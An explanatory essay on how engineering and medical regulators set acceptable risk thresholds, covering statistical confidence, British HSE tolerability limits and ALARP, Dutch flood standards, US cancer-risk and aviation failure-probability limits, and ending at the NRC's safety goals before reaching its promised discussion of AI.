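# How society sets acceptable risk thresholds in engineering and medicine, and what carries over to AI

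## What does a risk threshold consist of?

A risk threshold is a stated level of risk above which a regulator, profession or buyer rejects an activity, product or design. Engineers and doctors use thresholds because they cannot eliminate risk. Well-built bridges occasionally fall, and drugs that cure most patients harm a few. A threshold replaces the question of whether something is safe with two narrower ones: how much harm is too much, and how good the evidence must be that the harm stays below that level.

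In practice, a risk threshold consists of three numbers that people often confuse: the tolerable rate of harm, the confidence required from a test, and the result needed to pass it. Suppose a buyer will accept a valve that fails no more than once in 1,000 uses. Nobody can observe that rate directly. The maker can only test some valves, and a bad design may pass by chance, so the buyer also requires 95% confidence. These two numbers determine the pass mark that a technician applies at the test bench, which is 2,995 uses without a failure. A valve with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass that test just under 5% of the time.

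The 95% describes the test, so a valve that passes is not "95% safe". If a buyer asks for 99% confidence instead, the test lengthens to 4,603 uses, but the permitted failure rate is still 0.1%.

### Hazard, risk and the unit

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, set out much of the vocabulary in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which it still presented in 2024 as the description of how it makes decisions. A hazard is a thing's inherent potential to cause harm, and a risk is the chance that the hazard will harm someone, or something people value, in a specified way. Petrol is a hazard wherever it is kept, but the risk from a petrol store depends on how much petrol it holds, how the owner keeps it and who works nearby, all of which the owner can change.

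Individual risk is the chance that a given person dies from a particular hazard in a year. Regulators usually calculate it for a hypothetical person, such as a child who never leaves the house nearest to a nuclear plant. Calculating it for each real resident would be slow, and the results would go out of date whenever somebody moved.

Societal risk is the chance of accidents that kill many people at once. Suppose that 1,000 people live beside each of two plants. At one plant, small leaks kill one resident every 100 years on average. At the other, the only accidents are explosions, which happen once every 100,000 years on average and kill all 1,000 residents. Residents of both places face the same individual risk, 1 in 100,000 a year, and the long-run death toll is also the same. HSE observes that people are nonetheless more averse to the second kind of hazard and more likely to insist on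 strict regulation of it. Analysts show the difference with an FN-curve, which plots the frequency of accidents that kill N or more people against N.

HSE also separates "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks. A tolerable risk is one that society as a whole lives with to secure some benefit, confident that someone is controlling it. Not everyone exposed to the risk would necessarily agree to take it.

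A risk figure means little without its unit. HSE reports one death in 116,000 hang-gliding flights and one in 320,000 rock climbs, which makes a flight a little under three times as risky as a climb. But HSE also assumes that each pilot makes 50 flights a year and each climber 20 climbs, so the yearly risks are about 1 in 2,300 and 1 in 16,000, a sevenfold gap. In aviation, a rate per flight hour makes a ten-hour flight look ten times as risky as a one-hour flight, while a rate per flight makes them look equally risky. In medicine, the yearly risk of a treatment depends on how often the patient has it. The valve's one failure in 1,000 uses comes to nearly four failures a year if the valve opens ten times a day, but the valve may never fail if it opens only in an emergency.

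Very small risks are also hard to picture. The Open University's *Communicating risk* compares one in a million to about 30 seconds in a year, and adds that such a figure is typically an upper bound, so the true risk is probably lower and could be zero. The valve test also gives an upper bound. With no failures in 2,995 uses, it supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence.

### What a statistical test can show

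A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a claim that the tester will keep unless the data count strongly enough against it. For the valve, the cautious null hypothesis is that the design fails at least once in 1,000 uses. Two mistakes are then possible. A false positive is the acceptance of a bad design, and a false negative is the rejection of a good one. (The labels depend on what the test looks for. In a drug trial a false positive is a useless drug that seems to work.)

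The significance level, here 5%, is the chance of a false positive that the tester accepts when the null hypothesis is true. Power is the chance that the test detects a real effect of a stated size. The valve test has low power. A design that fails once in 10,000 uses, ten times better than the buyer requires, passes only about 74% of the time. *Product and Process Comparisons*, a handbook chapter from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that the tester picks the significance level but not the false-negative rate, which depends on how far the truth lies from the null hypothesis. For a fixed amount of testing, lowering one error rate raises the other.

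The same ideas take a different form in medicine and science, where most results are estimates with a margin of error. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) describes two hypothetical trials of one treatment, both of which find a difference of 3 between the treated and untreated groups. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate, is 2 in trial A and 1 in trial B. The difference divided by the standard error is therefore 1.5 for A and 3 for B.

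The usual cut-off for this ratio is 1.96. On the bell-shaped normal curve, 95% of results fall within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, and 2.5% fall beyond that range on each side. NIST's *Reference Tables* (2019) give 1.960 for very large samples and slightly more for small ones, because a small sample also leaves the size of the chance error uncertain. If only one direction matters, as when checking whether a valve is too unreliable, the whole 5% sits at one end and the cut-off drops to 1.645.

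Only trial B's estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The p-value expresses this comparison as the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis and every other assumption behind the calculation were true. It is 0.13 in A and 0.003 in B. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about −0.9 to 6.9 in A and from 1.0 to 5.0 in B. Only A's interval includes zero, which would mean no effect. But both trials produced the same estimate of the effect, and B's was just more precise, so it would be wrong to report that A found nothing.

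A p-value is calculated by assuming that the null hypothesis is true. Greenland and colleagues therefore flatly reject the most common misreading, which is that the p-value gives the probability that this hypothesis is true. In the valve example, if a maker submits 100 designs that all fail slightly more often than once in 1,000 uses, about five will pass at 95% confidence even though all of them are bad. To work out the probability that a particular design is good, the buyer would also need to know how common good designs were among those submitted, which the test does not measure.

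It is easy to make the same mistake with confidence intervals. The 95% in a 95% interval is the share of intervals that would contain the true value if researchers repeated the whole procedure many times and all its assumptions held. It is not the chance that a particular interval contains the true value, or the share of later estimates that will fall inside that interval. According to Greenland and colleagues, the estimate from a second study of equal precision has an 83% chance of falling inside the first study's interval.

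All of this assumes that the test is run and reported honestly. If a maker runs the valve test twenty times and submits only the one clean run, the certificate is worthless. This is why the American Statistical Association insists that researchers disclose how many analyses they ran (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). The association also warns against basing business or policy decisions only on whether a p-value passes a threshold, though it grants that practical decisions often require a yes or a no. Regulators constantly face such decisions, since they must either let the valve ship or not. They can set the threshold before the data arrive and consider the quality of the test as well as its result.

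In statistics, a critical value is a cut-off, such as 1.96, calculated from a formula once the tester has chosen a significance level. Hospital laboratories use the same term for a patient's test result that is "at such variance with normal as to be life-threatening" unless someone acts promptly, a definition quoted in *Analysis of laboratory critical values at a referral Spanish tertiary university hospital*. *Critical insights* recounts that George Lundberg introduced this idea in 1972. Laboratories have no formula for setting these limits. The literature shows no consensus on them, and each laboratory agrees its own list with its physicians. The two senses share only the idea of a measured number at which someone's decision changes.

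### Which rules bind

A threshold's force depends on where it is written down.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature | Everyone within its scope |
| Regulation | A minister or agency, under powers from a statute | Everyone within its scope, as law |
| Official guidance | A regulator | Nobody, formally |
| Consensus standard | A standards organisation, through committees of interested parties | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts it |
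| Professional code | A professional body | Its members, through discipline |

The lower rows carry more weight in practice than the last column suggests. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Good guidance practices* (2019) describes guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as the agency's interpretation of a regulatory issue. The FDA states that its guidance binds neither the agency nor the public, and a company may take another approach if it satisfies the law. But in *Comment from Public Member Erika Lietzan* (2020), a submission to the federal body that advises on administrative procedure, Lietzan reports that FDA staff are "somewhat bound" in practice, because agency lawyers use the regulation to force a review of decisions that depart from guidance. A company that follows the guidance can therefore expect an easier review than one that argues for a better approach.

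Britain has an intermediate form, the Approved Code of Practice. Ignoring one is not in itself an offence. But if prosecutors prove that an employer charged with breaching health and safety law did not follow the relevant part of the code, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. HSE explains that a court can then find the employer at fault unless the employer shows that it complied with the law in some other way.

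Consensus standards get their authority from how committees make them. A 2004 US statute, quoted in Contreras (2019), defines a standards organisation by its procedures: openness, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and consensus. The US Office of Management and Budget directs agencies towards voluntary consensus standards, partly to save the cost of writing their own, and HSE treats standards and professional institutions' guidance as possible evidence of good practice.

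Numerical limits tend to sit low in this hierarchy, where a regulator can revise them faster than a legislature can amend an Act. The general duties in Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act specify no failure rate and only require protecting people "so far as is reasonably practicable". HSE describes its own numerical limits as guidelines to be used with common sense.

### Why the choice is partly a value judgement

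The Open University says, roughly, that scientists measure the risk and society decides what is tolerable. This is right for the tolerated level of harm, since no experiment could show that one valve failure in 1,000 is tolerable and two are not. HSE acknowledges that its boundaries come from deliberation and negotiation and reflect the "value preferences of stakeholders" as well as what is practicable.

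In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the American philosopher Richard Rudner (1953) argued that choosing a confidence level requires a value judgement, although it looks more like a technical matter. He began from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. People rightly demand much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. In statistical work, scientists make this judgement when they choose a significance or confidence level. Rudner quoted a textbook of the time on there being "nothing sacred" about the usual levels, and NIST still calls the choice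 "somewhat arbitrary".

The valve makes the trade visible. All three rows below keep the tolerated failure rate at one in 1,000.

| Confidence required | Uses without failure | Chance that a design ten times better than required passes |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,609 | 85% |
| 95% | 2,995 | 74% |
| 99% | 4,603 | 63% |

80% may be plenty for a valve that waters a garden, while 99% may be too little for one that feeds oxygen to a patient. Every number in the table can be calculated with statistics, but the choice of row can't, because the two kinds of error harm different people. Passing a bad valve harms the user, while rejecting a good one harms the maker and anyone who needed the valve. This is now part of ordinary teaching. For example, XYZ Homework's *Mostly Harmless Statistics* advises students to set a low significance level, before collecting any data, when a false positive could kill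 people.

Critics replied that a scientist need only report how probable the hypothesis is and can leave acceptance to others. Rudner answered that reporting a probability of 0.97 already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 0.97. This answer is weaker than his main argument, because a person can hold a degree of belief without first accepting a further claim about it. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics rightly faulted Rudner's argument, but argues that scientists who advise policy makers still cannot avoid value judgements, for practical reasons.

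Even if the critics' reply succeeds, it changes little for risk thresholds. An engineer may report only a probability, but somebody must still approve or refuse the valve, and that person needs a rule for how much doubt to allow. The regulator then makes the value judgement instead of the engineer. Rudner wanted scientists to make such judgements openly and precisely, because those who make them without noticing leave part of their method uncontrolled.

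## How is a tolerable level of risk chosen?

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, asked HSE to publish the levels of risk it considered tolerable. Until then, British officials had tended to leave such questions to experts, many of whom thought the figures too uncertain for the public to grasp. Others thought discussing them would only provoke objections to things that bothered nobody. HSE published an answer in 1988 and revised it after a second inquiry, into a new station at Hinkley Point. The revised version, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), explains step by step how HSE got from accident statistics to a set of limits.

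### Comparing a risk with those people already run

HSE began by looking for the highest yearly risk of death that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. It put this at about 1 in 1,000, the level for groups such as offshore oil workers, coal-face miners and roofers. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, ran higher risks. HSE therefore set 1 in 1,000 a year as the highest risk that any substantial group should bear for a large part of a working life.

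The limit for members of the public is stricter, because people accept much less risk when others impose it on them than when they choose it. HSE wrote that it "seems clear" that the public limit should be at least ten times lower than the workers' limit, which gives 1 in 10,000 a year. It added that this figure "as it happens" equalled the average risk of dying in a traffic accident.

Michael Barnes, who ran the Hinkley Point inquiry, wanted a limit of 1 in 100,000. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for any large plant in any industry, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations because they could broadly achieve it. HSE rejected his proposal for an average of 1 in 5,000 for a plant's workers because the average depends on whom the operator counts, so a plant could improve its figure by including more office staff.

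The last number, 1 in a million a year, is a floor. HSE judged that a risk this low, roughly that of electrocution at home, "does not worry us or cause us to alter our ordinary behaviour", and called it broadly acceptable. Nobody has to spend more money to reduce such a risk as long as existing precautions stay in place.

So only the top and bottom of the scale come from comparison with other risks. The factor of ten is a round-number judgement, and the nuclear benchmark reflects what engineers could deliver. The scheme still spread beyond nuclear power. When HSE consulted on extending it, it reported that respondents accepted the framework as universally applicable, and the 2001 document kept the limits for workers and the public.

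These comparisons are now out of date, however. More than 5,000 people a year died on British roads when HSE wrote its paper. TRL (2026), a transport research company, gives 1,538 deaths for 2025, or about 1 in 44,000 for a population of some 68 million. For someone living beside a plant that only just meets the public limit, the risk of being killed by the plant would now be more than four times the average risk of dying on the roads. Work has also become safer. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* puts the average worker's yearly risk of death below 1 in 100,000, whereas the 1992 paper gave about 1 in 20,000 for manufacturing. If the limits are based on the risks people already tolerate, there is a decent case for lowering them.

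A deeper problem is whether people accept the risks they run. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr assumed that society as a whole does, because it adjusts by trial and error until risks and benefits are roughly in balance. On that assumption, existing death rates show what risks people will accept. Starr plotted deaths per hour of exposure against a dollar estimate of each activity's benefit. For the same benefit, people seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities such as skiing as from involuntary ones such as living with electric power. Accepted risk also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could be about eight times as dangerous.

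For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked 76 residents of Eugene, Oregon, to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies and to say how safe each one should be. The participants considered many of the existing risks too high, and their ratings of risk did not consistently rise with their ratings of benefit. They allowed more risk where exposure was voluntary, but they also cared about whether a hazard was familiar, controllable or dreaded.

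The survey undermines Starr's premise, although 76 people from one Oregon town can't establish what a society prefers, and people answering a questionnaire can ask for more safety without giving anything up. People may live with a death rate because they don't know about it or can't change it, and a roofer may take the job because it is the only one available. HSE's approach is less exposed to this objection than Starr's because HSE used comparisons as an aid to judgement, acknowledged that equal risks from two hazards can mean different things to people, and wrote that the final decision is not for experts alone.

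### Weighing cost against lives

British law requires employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even if a plant already meets the limit. The meaning of that phrase comes mainly from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in which the Court of Appeal had to decide whether it was reasonably practicable to secure the roof and sides of a road in a mine. Lord Justice Asquith said the risk must be weighed against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble". The employer escapes liability only by showing a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared to the sacrifice.

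Under ALARP, a measure goes ahead unless its costs exceed its benefits by a wide margin, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit test requires its benefits to exceed its costs. The employer must prove that the costs are that much greater. HSE adds that employers cannot skip a measure because they are unable to afford it, since the duty is the same for rich and poor firms.

How wide the margin must be is less clear. In the same case, Lord Justice Tucker said that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should carry. HSE infers that the margin should widen as the risk grows, but it has no formula for this. *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* gives HSE inspectors a rough scale for major hazards such as chemical plants. Close to the broadly acceptable level, an employer can refuse a measure only if it costs at least one or two times its benefit. At the boundary of intolerable risk, the measure must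 cost at least 10 times its benefit before the employer can refuse it. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* says that a factor above 10 is unlikely.

To make the comparison, an employer needs a price for safety. British officials call it the value of a prevented fatality, and economists elsewhere usually call it the value of a statistical life. Suppose each of 100,000 people would pay £20 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. Together they would pay £2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The *Green Book 2026*, the UK Treasury's manual for appraising public projects, stresses that the figure prices a small change in risk and is not the value of a life. It argues that leaving the figure out would in effect price safety at zero.

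Suppose a safety system costs £1 million and halves a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death for 20 people over 30 years. Each person's yearly risk falls by 1 in 20,000. Across 20 people and 30 years, that is 0.03 expected deaths prevented, worth £60,000 at £2 million per death prevented.

The current official figure is slightly higher. HSE's *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts a fatal injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest is financial, such as lost output. Other departments and the rail regulator take their value from the Department for Transport. Some critics think the official values are far too low. The London Economic reported on an academic study that called the UK figure, then about £1.8 million, invalid and proposed £8.59 million. The choice matters a great deal in this example:

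| Value per prevented death | Benefit of the system | Cost divided by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| £2,000,000 | £60,000 | 16.7 |
| £2,264,000 | £67,920 | 14.7 |
| £8,590,000 | £257,700 | 3.9 |

If the 20 people are neighbours of the plant, their risk is exactly at the limit for the public, so a factor of about 10 applies. At the official value, the company could probably refuse to install the system for £1 million but would have to install it if it cost £600,000. At the critics' value, it would have to install the system even for £1 million.

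Even the refusal is open to doubt, because the HSE checklist warns that the inputs may be uncertain by a factor of three or more, and that exceeding the permitted factor by less than this is not a compelling reason to reject a measure. Here 14.7 is only about 1.5 times the permitted 10. If the 20 people are workers, their risk is well below the limit of 1 in 1,000, so a smaller factor would be enough and the company's case for refusing would be stronger.

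The method gives surprisingly low sums for rare disasters. One example in the checklist is an explosion that would kill 20 people and injure 340, with a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year at a plant with 25 years to run. Using values from 2003, HSE calculates that eliminating the risk would be worth £9,283. With a factor of 10, the company might reasonably have to spend about £93,000. The arithmetic is right, since there is only a 1 in 4,000 chance that the explosion ever happens, but the result depends almost entirely on a frequency that nobody can observe. The sum would be ten times higher if the true frequency were ten times higher.

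Regulators therefore restrict what such calculations can do. A cost-benefit analysis can't justify an intolerable risk or, as a rule, excuse a company from following established good practice, which decides most ALARP questions without any calculation. ORR's *Assessing whether risks on Britain's railways have been reduced SFAIRP* (2025), internal guidance at the Office of Rail and Road, likewise says that the analysis should not be a company's only argument. (SFAIRP, "so far as is reasonably practicable", is the wording of the statute, and regulators treat it as the same test.)

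### Finding the cheapest level of risk

Under ALARP, each proposed measure is judged separately. The Dutch mathematician David van Dantzig instead looked for the level of risk at which the total cost to society is lowest. The North Sea flood of 1953 had killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands, and the government's Delta Committee needed to know how high to build the dikes. Van Dantzig published his answer in *Economic Decision Problems for Flood Prevention* (1956).

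In the simplest version of his model, raising a dike costs k per metre and a flood causes a loss V. The yearly probability of a flood, p, falls exponentially with the added height h:

p = p₀ exp(−αh)

Here p₀ is the probability before the work starts, and α measures how quickly extra height helps. The average yearly loss is pV. At a discount rate δ, a loss of pV every year for ever is equivalent to a single payment today of pV/δ. The total cost is therefore

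C(h) = kh + (V/δ) p₀ exp(−αh)

The first term grows as the dike rises, and the second shrinks. The total is lowest where one more metre would cost exactly as much as it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives k = αpV/δ, so the best flood probability is

p = kδ/(αV)

Suppose that raising a dike costs €100 million per metre, the discount rate is 4%, α is 3 per metre (so that each metre makes floods about 20 times rarer) and a flood would cost €20 billion. The best yearly flood probability is then 1 in 15,000. If twice as much property lies behind the dike, it becomes 1 in 30,000, and halving the discount rate has the same effect. The present danger, p₀, does not appear in the answer at all. It determines how much the builders must add to the dike, but not how safe the finished dike should be. (Writers of building codes apply similar reasoning to the strength of structures.)

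The formula leaves out the fixed costs of each round of construction, the rising sea, and the growing wealth behind a dike. Carel Eijgenraam and colleagues included these factors in *Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (2014) and found that the best policy is to raise dikes in large, occasional steps and let the flood probability change between them. Someone must also decide how to count deaths in V, which returns us to the argument over the value of a prevented fatality.

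A more serious objection is that the cheapest outcome overall can be bad for particular people. In the example above, a village where a flood would cost only €500 million gets a flood probability of 1 in 375, because there is little property to protect. Since 2017 Dutch law has therefore also limited each person's risk. By 2050, nobody living behind one of the country's main flood defences should face a yearly chance of more than 1 in 100,000 of dying in a flood. If a flood would kill 1 in 200 of the villagers, allowing for evacuation, the flood probability can be no higher than 1 in 500, so the village gets a better dike than its property alone would justify.

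The Dutch standards are stricter than the ceiling requires where a flood would threaten many people or much wealth. Most stretches of dike now have a standard between 1 in 300 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Combining the two methods seems better than using either alone, because the optimum directs money to where it prevents the most damage, and the ceiling protects people who would get too little protection from the optimum alone.

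### Treating a risk as negligible

American regulators of cancer-causing chemicals instead looked for a risk small enough to ignore. No practical animal experiment can demonstrate a risk that low. If 100 mice receive a chemical and none develops a tumour, then by the arithmetic of the valve test, we can be 95% confident only that the risk at that dose is below about 3%. In *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961), Nathan Mantel and Ray Bryan of the US National Cancer Institute proposed extrapolating from the tested dose to a much lower one, using a deliberately cautious assumption about how slowly risk falls as the dose falls.

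They also needed a target risk, and suggested 1 in 100 million as "virtual safety", a figure they assumed for the sake of the method and did not derive from anything. With that target, their rule would permit a dose about 5,300 times smaller than the tested one after the clean result in 100 mice, compared with about 730 times smaller for a target of 1 in a million.

The FDA took up the idea because of a problem with livestock drugs. US law let farmers give animals a drug that could cause cancer only if no residue remained in the meat, but chemists kept learning to detect smaller traces. In 1973 the agency proposed to define "no residue" by Mantel and Bryan's method, with their target of 1 in 100 million. Its 1977 rule changed the target to 1 in a million, because it had decided that the stricter figure would heavily restrict drugs for little gain in health. Regulators later applied the new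 figure to other risks. For example, the US Environmental Protection Agency's 1990 rule for cleaning up contaminated land sets the acceptable lifetime cancer risk between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, with 1 in a million as the starting point.

In *The Myth of 10⁻⁶ as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991), the toxicologist Kathryn Kelly traced this history and found no study or public debate behind the one-in-a-million figure. One can defend it after the fact on the grounds that roughly four in ten Americans develop cancer at some point, so no survey could detect an additional one in a million. But this argument works just as well for 1 in 100,000, and it considers only one person and one chemical at a time. If all 340 million or so Americans were exposed to a chemical at this level of risk, it would cause about 340 cancers over their lifetimes, or roughly five a year. A hundred such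 chemicals would cause about 500 a year. Whether that is negligible surely depends on how much it would cost to prevent.

The British and American figures are both one in a million, but they cover different periods. HSE's is a yearly risk of death, which adds up to about 1 in 14,000 over 70 years. The American figure covers a lifetime, so it is about 70 times stricter. The American calculation also usually starts from a cautious upper estimate of the chemical's potency, which makes it stricter still.

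### Limiting accidents that kill many people

All the limits so far concern either one person's risk or a total cost. Neither captures the public's particular aversion to disasters.

HSE again looked for precedents in its 1992 paper. After safety improvements at the oil and chemical installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, analysts calculated a yearly chance of about 1 in 5,000 of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties. The specification for the Thames Barrier, which protects London from tidal floods, required the chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be less than 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE concluded that 1 in 1,000 a year was perhaps the highest chance of a major disaster that society would tolerate. It said society should aim for less than 1 in 5,000, and for a still lower chance where it could choose whether to run the risk at all.

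Applying this to nuclear power was harder. Any reactor in a national programme could have the accident, so the total risk depends on the number of reactors as well as the limit for each plant. Most deaths from a release of radiation would also come from cancers years later, which are hard to compare with drownings. HSE chose to consider an accident that would eventually kill between 100 and 1,000 people, and estimated that 20 to 50 modern reactors together would be about as likely to kill some hundreds of people as the Canvey installations. In the 1988 version, HSE had called one considerable accident in 10,000 years just tolerable for a whole programme of reactors. By 1992 it thought it "difficult or impossible" to say from risk estimates alone how many reactors the country could tolerate.

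The 2001 document gave one firm limit for industrial sites. An accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which inspectors of major chemical sites used until HSE withdrew it, extended this limit to other death tolls by assuming that the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths. The limit was therefore once in 1,000 years for accidents with ten or more deaths, and once in 50,000 years for those with 500 or more. The guidance set the broadly acceptable frequencies 100 times lower, also by assumption.

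Dutch planners long used a steeper line for hazardous sites, on which an accident with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times less likely. For 50 deaths the limit was 1 in 2.5 million a year, 500 times stricter than the British point. Two neighbouring countries with similar industries could hardly differ this much if their limits were based on evidence about what people tolerate. Much of the difference comes from how much extra weight each country gives to large accidents, and HSE wavered on this. The withdrawn guidance noted that research had questioned mathematical allowances for aversion to large accidents, and it favoured counting expected deaths, which treats one accident with ten deaths the same as ten accidents with one death each. It also stated that HSE did not then enforce risk reductions where the only concern was societal risk.

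Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) argue in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* that engineers who apply these limits often get them wrong. They are consultants to the chemical industry, and their evidence is mostly their own experience, so it does not show how common the errors are. But they also cite an earlier HSE review that found companies' targets poorly justified. Companies use these targets to decide how reliable an automatic shutdown system must be, so a lax target leaves a plant underprotected, and an overly strict one makes the company pay for equipment it does not need.

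One person's risk does not depend on how many others are exposed, so the individual limit should not be divided by the number of people at risk. This is a common error, and it turns a limit of 1 in 100,000 for one person into 1 in a million for ten. The number of people matters only for societal risk, which needs its own limit. Another error is to apply only the individual limit to an accident that could kill dozens, where Stanley and colleagues expect the societal limit to be much stricter.

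Companies can also go wrong by comparing the risk from a single accident scenario with a limit meant to cover all the risks a person faces. Suppose that a worker faces 20 possible accidents, each with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 of killing him. Each risk is a tenth of the 1 in 1,000 limit, but together they add up to about 1 in 500, twice the limit. To use the limit in design, the company must first divide it among the scenarios.

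## How is a target for an aircraft or a reactor divided among its parts?

Like the company with 20 accident scenarios, the designer of an aircraft or power station has to give each part a share of the overall limit. That share determines how reliable a single pump or sensor must be. Aviation and nuclear regulators do this in different ways, but both rely on multiplying small probabilities, which works only if the failures are independent.

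### Aviation's one in a billion

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains in an appendix how British officials arrived at aviation's best-known risk figure while certifying Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that severe accidents happened about once in every million flight hours. They attributed roughly a tenth of these to the design of aircraft systems, such as hydraulics and flight controls, so they wanted Concorde to have fewer than one severe accident caused by its systems in 10 million flight hours.

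Proving this directly would have meant analysing every hazard and adding up the probabilities, which they found impractical. They assumed instead that no more than 100 failure conditions could be catastrophic, and gave each an equal share of the total. (A failure condition is a state of the aircraft that results from one or more failures, such as the loss of all hydraulic power.)

10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

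The FAA adopted this approach in 1982 and has kept the limit of one in a billion. The first two inputs were rough estimates and the third was an assumption. An aircraft with 1,000 catastrophic failure conditions could meet the limit for each one and still exceed the total tenfold. The FAA defends the limit because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. That record supports the limit and its accompanying engineering rules as a whole, but it can't show that one in a billion is better than three in a billion. The FAA may accept a calculated result up to three times the limit, because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to tell the difference.

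The FAA states that the one-in-a-billion figure is not a goal for the accident rate, or even an expectation. Meeting it also does not excuse a design in which a single failure could be catastrophic. Designers must assume that any one component will fail during any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the aircraft would survive. The exceptions include certain control jams, brake failures and bursting engine rotors, which other rules cover. Designers also need not assume that a single failure coincides with extremely rare weather or operating conditions. They can leave out a failure so implausible that any experienced engineer would rule it out, but they can't use probabilities to argue for this. Finally, a calculated probability below one in a billion is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. Nobody could confirm such a low rate by testing, so the number always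 comes from a model, and a failure in service is good evidence that the model is wrong.

### How severity sets the limit

Less serious failure conditions have looser limits. The last column below shows how often a single condition would occur across a fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, if its rate were exactly at the limit.

| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Frequency in the fleet |
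|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 times a year |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or more work for the crew, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 | 30 times a year |
| Hazardous | A few serious or fatal injuries, or a crew too overloaded to be relied on | 1 in 10 million | Once in about 3 years |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | Once in about 330 years |

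The FAA also defines the catastrophic limit in words, as a condition not expected to occur during the life of all aircraft of one type. For a very large fleet, the numerical limit is less strict than this definition. If 5,000 aircraft each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, a condition exactly at the numerical limit has about a 36% chance of occurring at least once.

Aircraft makers assign the severity classes early in a design, in a functional hazard assessment. They go through everything the aircraft does, such as braking or keeping the cabin pressurised, and ask what would happen if each function stopped or operated at the wrong time. The FAA calls this step "necessarily qualitative", but it determines how strict the requirements are. Moving a condition from catastrophic to major allows it to happen 10,000 times as often and allows a single failure to cause it. Minor conditions need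 no probability calculation.

### Failures that nobody notices

For the serious classes, engineers usually draw a fault tree, which works back from the failure condition to the combinations of component failures that could produce it. If a combination needs two independent failures, the engineers multiply their probabilities. If several combinations could each produce the condition, they add the results.

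A backup complicates this calculation if it can fail without anyone noticing, which the FAA calls a latent failure. The FAA's circular works through an example with flights of 2.5 hours. In the first combination of two parts, the crew would notice at once if the first part failed. That part fails once in 10 million hours, so the chance that it fails during a flight is 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The second part fails four times in a million hours, but its failure can stay hidden for up to 1,000 hours, so the chance that it has already failed by the end of that period is 4 × 10⁻³.

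2.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4 × 10⁻³ = 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ per flight

This is 0.4 in a billion per flight hour, which is below the limit. The FAA still rejects the design, because the hidden failure has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and the limit for such failures is 1 in 1,000. An aircraft that has lost its backup is one failure away from disaster, which is what the ban on single failures was meant to prevent. The combined figure doesn't show this because it averages a few such aircraft with many sound ones.

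Checking the hidden part every 250 hours would reduce the chance of a hidden failure by the end of each interval to 1 in 1,000. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* shows that the chance averaged over the interval between checks is about half the chance at the end. Without the more frequent checks, even this average is 2 in 1,000, which is too high.

Another combination in the example fails the FAA's test for the opposite reason. Its hidden failure lasts at most 10 hours and has only a 1 in 100,000 probability of being present. But the other part fails twice in 100,000 hours, and once a backup has failed, the FAA allows the remaining part to fail only about once in 100,000 hours. All seven combinations add up to about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, so a maker who looked only at the total would have approved the system.

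### From public health to the reactor core

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its targets on the risk to people living near a plant instead of a count of failure conditions. In 1986, seven years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, it declared that a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and it translated this into two objectives. For people within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be at most 0.1% of their risk from all other accidents. For people within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be at most 0.1% of their fatal cancer risk from all other causes.

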